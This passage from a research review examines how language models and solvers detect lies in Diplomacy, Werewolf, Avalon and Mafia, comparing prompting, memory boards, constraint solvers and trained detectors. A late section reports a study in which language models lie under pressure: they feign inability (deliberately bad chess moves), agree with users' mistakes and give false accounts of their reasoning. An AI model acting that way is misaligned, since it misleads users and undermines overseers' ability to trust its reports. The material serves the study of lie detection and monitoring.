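With the step-by-step instruction, Llama flagged 245 messages as lies, about seven times as many as without it. It caught 23 lies, 18 more than before, but flagging 245 messages at random would catch about 20 on average, and 23 or more about one time in five. The instruction therefore did not clearly make Llama better at telling lies from honest messages. Its Lying-F1 rose but remained below the score for flagging every message.

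The original alignment prompt already asked for short reasons, so the test measured only the effect of asking for more reasoning. The test also used a single small model from 2024. The researchers suggest that CICERO's predicted moves may not represent what the sender intends, in which case more careful reasoning about them would not help.

The game values helped Llama even less. It flagged more than half of the messages and caught 46 lies, when random flagging would have caught about 45. Llama had no examples of what an ordinary bait or switch looks like, and it may have treated positive values as suspicious because of their names. A network trained on labelled messages can learn which combinations of values matter.

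### Keeping a record of what each player knows

A model that judges each statement in Werewolf separately has to go back through a growing transcript each time to infer what the speaker knew. Kang and colleagues therefore added a memory module to their MIDA tests on One Night Ultimate Werewolf.

The module keeps a file for each player, which the researchers call a memory board. It lists the player's apparent role and night actions, what they have seen and heard, facts established about them, and whom they have accused or supported. After each statement, the model receives the current board and the conversation so far, and proposes changes. The prompt includes an instruction to leave a field unknown if the evidence is weak. When the model judges a statement, it receives an extract from the board along with the transcript.

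Suppose a player claims to be the Seer and says they saw that Bob is a villager. The board can record this claim without treating it as fact. If the player later says they looked at the centre cards instead, the earlier claim is easy to find.

Every reported measure improved for both models in the novices' games.

| Measure | GPT-4o mini | With memory | Qwen2.5-VL 7B | With memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
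| Overall accuracy | 66.3% | 70.7% | 76.4% | 77.9% |
| Accuracy on true and false statements | 39.4% | 41.7% | 33.9% | 36.2% |
| Macro-precision | 43.6% | 46.5% | 53.3% | 60.9% |
| Macro-recall | 47.3% | 50.2% | 47.1% | 48.3% |
| Macro-F1 | 44.5% | 47.8% | 48.8% | 50.4% |

The 2.3-point gain on true and false statements amounts to three more correct answers out of about 127 for each model, which could easily be luck. Most of the rise in overall accuracy came from neutral statements, which account for about 33 of GPT-4o mini's 36 extra correct answers. The largest gain, in Qwen's macro-precision, may also reflect only a few answers, because that measure gives every label equal weight, however rarely the model uses it.

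Kang and colleagues do not report the memory module's F1 on false statements, so the module may not have caught more lies. The three extra correct answers could all be for honest statements that the model had previously judged false.

The structure of the memory seems to matter. With a more conventional memory, which retrieves relevant earlier text, GPT-4o mini classified 38 true and false statements correctly (29.9%), compared with 53 with the memory board. But the board's advantage disappeared when the researchers added information about the speaker's face or voice. With face information and memory together, accuracy was 25.2%.

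The module also depends on the model it is meant to help. If GPT-4o mini wrongly records a werewolf's claim as an established fact, the error stays on the board and can affect every later judgment.

### Leaving the deduction to a solver

In *CSP4SDG*, Xu, Meng and colleagues (2025) used a language model only to extract information from the game, and a conventional program to deduce the players' roles. They tested this on Mafia and Avalon. In Avalon, players vote on who will go on a series of quests, and a hidden evil side can make the quests fail.

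The program is a constraint solver. It lists every possible assignment of roles to players and compares each one with four kinds of information, which GPT-4.1 mini extracts from the game log.

| Type | Example | Effect on the possible assignments |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | The game reveals that the night's victim was a bystander | Rules out any in which the victim had another role |
| Phenomenon | A quest receives two "fail" cards | Rules out any with fewer than two evil players on the quest |
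| Assertion | A player claims to be Percival, a role on the good side | Multiplies the score of those that fit by a large weight |
| Hypothesis | A player voices a suspicion or votes against a team | Adds a small amount to the score of those that fit |

For an assignment *a* that survives the first two tests, the score is

*S*(*a*) = *w*ⁿ × (1 + *h*)

where *w* is the weight of an assertion, *n* is the number of assertions that fit the assignment, and *h* is the total weight of the hypotheses that fit. Dividing each score by the sum of all the scores gives a probability.

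Suppose two assignments remain and *w* is 10. The first fits an assertion that the second contradicts, and a suspicion with a weight of 0.2 fits only the second. Their scores are 10 and 1.2, so the first has a probability of 89%.

If the assertion was a lie, the solver now assigns 89% probability to the wrong answer. The solver gives a werewolf's claim the same weight as a villager's, and rejects a claim completely only when the hard evidence rules it out. The method therefore detects lies that conflict with known events or with enough other claims, but it cannot tell that one speaker is less trustworthy than another.

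Even so, it did much better than prompting in 21 six-player games of Avalon. In nearly all of these games, no good player lied about their role. The table shows the average probability that each method gave to a player's true role. An observer sees only public information, while Percival and Merlin have private clues about other players.

| Point of view | Guessing | GPT-4o mini | GPT-4o mini with the solver's results | Solver alone |
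|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside observer | 0.27 | 0.14 | 0.19 | 0.34 |
| Ordinary good player | 0.33 | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Percival | 0.40 | 0.16 | 0.48 | 0.76 |
| Merlin | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.42 | 0.65 |

GPT-4o mini did worse than guessing from every point of view in the table. Weak deduction may be only part of the reason, because the model also had to write out a full set of probabilities for six players. The comparison may be unfair for players with private clues, since the paper's description of the prompt mentions only the conversation and public events. The observer's row avoids this problem, and the solver does modestly better than guessing in that row.

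The conversation seems to have hurt the prompted model. In six-player games sampled from a larger collection of Avalon games without dialogue, it gave the true role an average probability of 0.28 from the observer's point of view, about the same as guessing. Players' claims helped the solver, raising its observer score from 0.28 with hard evidence alone to 0.33.

Suspicions were less reliable than hard evidence and assertions. In Mafia, the solver's most likely assignment gave 90% of players the right role when it used hard evidence alone or with assertions, but 76% when it also used all of the hypotheses. Mafia members accuse innocent people on purpose, and innocent people accuse one another by mistake.

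Giving GPT-4o mini the solver's results did not fix the problem either. A correct calculation in the prompt does not help if the model cannot tell how much to rely on it. For an ordinary good player, the solver scored 0.60, but GPT-4o mini scored 0.12 even after seeing the solver's answer. Llama was similarly unable to use bait, switch and edge.

Xu and colleagues argue that the weakness is conceptual, because larger models did little better. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash all scored 0.15 or 0.16 as observers. But none of these is a reasoning model, and all are at least a generation older than the models of late 2026. A current model might work through the possible assignments by itself or write a program to do it.

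*Bayesian Social Deduction with Graph-Informed Language Models* (2025) also divides the work, in this case for Avalon, between a language model that reads the conversation and a factor graph that tracks the probabilities. The graph links each player's unknown role to the evidence about it. The paper reports strong play even with small language models.

Diplomacy has no secret roles for a solver to deduce. A solver could detect that a player had promised the same fleet to two neighbours, because the player can't keep both promises. But the neighbours would first have to share their private messages, and the player might not yet have decided which promise to break.

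### Whether a trained detector can recognise new kinds of lie

CTRL-D's results suggest that training on labelled examples can achieve what prompting has not, and a newer study of Avalon supports this. Saad, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AVCORP*, annotated 5,000 statements from 250 games with the speakers' tactics and with reasoning about what players believed and whom they suspected. They trained Qwen3-8B, a model about as small as the Llama in the Diplomacy tests. On 25 games kept out of training, their best detector beat GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and matched Claude Opus 5.5. The trained detectors also did better than the untrained Qwen on 20 games played by people.

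However, all of those games were Avalon, and a detector may learn what lies look like in one setting without learning anything about lying in general. Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026), working in Anthropic's fellowship programme, tested this with lies told by language models in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*. They collected about 200,000 labelled examples from eight families of models in 12 settings. The lies included contradicting a fact the model had stated correctly elsewhere, pretending to be unable to do something, agreeing with a user's mistake and giving a false account of its reasoning.

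To label the lies, the researchers asked a model a question neutrally, then asked it again under pressure, for instance by giving the model the role of a company spokesperson. If the second answer contradicted the first, they counted it as a possible lie, and GPT-5 checked these cases. This check changed about a quarter of the labels, so even with full access to the records, it was often hard to separate lies from confusion.

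They then trained models from Google's Gemma 3 family on half of the types of lie and tested them on the other half. They measured performance with AUROC, the probability that the detector gives a randomly chosen lie a higher score than a randomly chosen honest answer. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on the types of lie used in training, but reached only 0.70–0.75 on new types, barely better than prompting the same models without training.

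The detectors transferred between settings that looked alike. Training on false claims of being unable to read ASCII art helped with deliberately bad chess moves, which also involve a pretended inability. But training on factual lies did not help with role-play, and combining more types of training data did not improve performance on new types. Hopkins and colleagues conclude that the detectors had learned the surface features of each setting.

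Larger models often did better with no training. Qwen3-235B reached an AUROC of 0.98–0.99 when simply asked whether there had been a lie. Models also spotted lies better when asked about "the assistant" in a transcript than when asked about themselves, perhaps because a model playing a role tends to stay in character.

A large model may not detect lies in Diplomacy as well as it did in these tests. The models often knew the facts behind the answers they judged, and the transcript could include the instruction or threat that had prompted the lie. A Diplomacy player sees no such instruction, and a promise about next turn has no correct answer to check it against. The labels in these tests also record contradictions between a model's answers, while the Diplomacy labels record what senders said they meant.

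Half of the examples in the training experiments were lies, compared with about 5% of Diplomacy messages. This difference does not affect AUROC, but it does affect how often a detector's flags are right. If the detector's scores for lies and honest messages follow bell curves of equal width, a detector with an AUROC of 0.95 would catch about 85% of lies while flagging 10% of honest messages. In Diplomacy, only about three in ten of its flags would be right. With an AUROC of 0.72, typical of the new types of lie, and the same 10% of honest messages flagged, it would catch about a third of lies, and one in seven of its flags would be right.

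CTRL-D may have the same weakness as the Gemma detectors. Its test on Meta's games involved new players, but the game and map were the same and the vocabulary was much the same. Wongkamjan and colleagues suggest trying the method next on Avalon, where a proposal names a team instead of a set of orders. That would require a new value function and probably new labelled lies.
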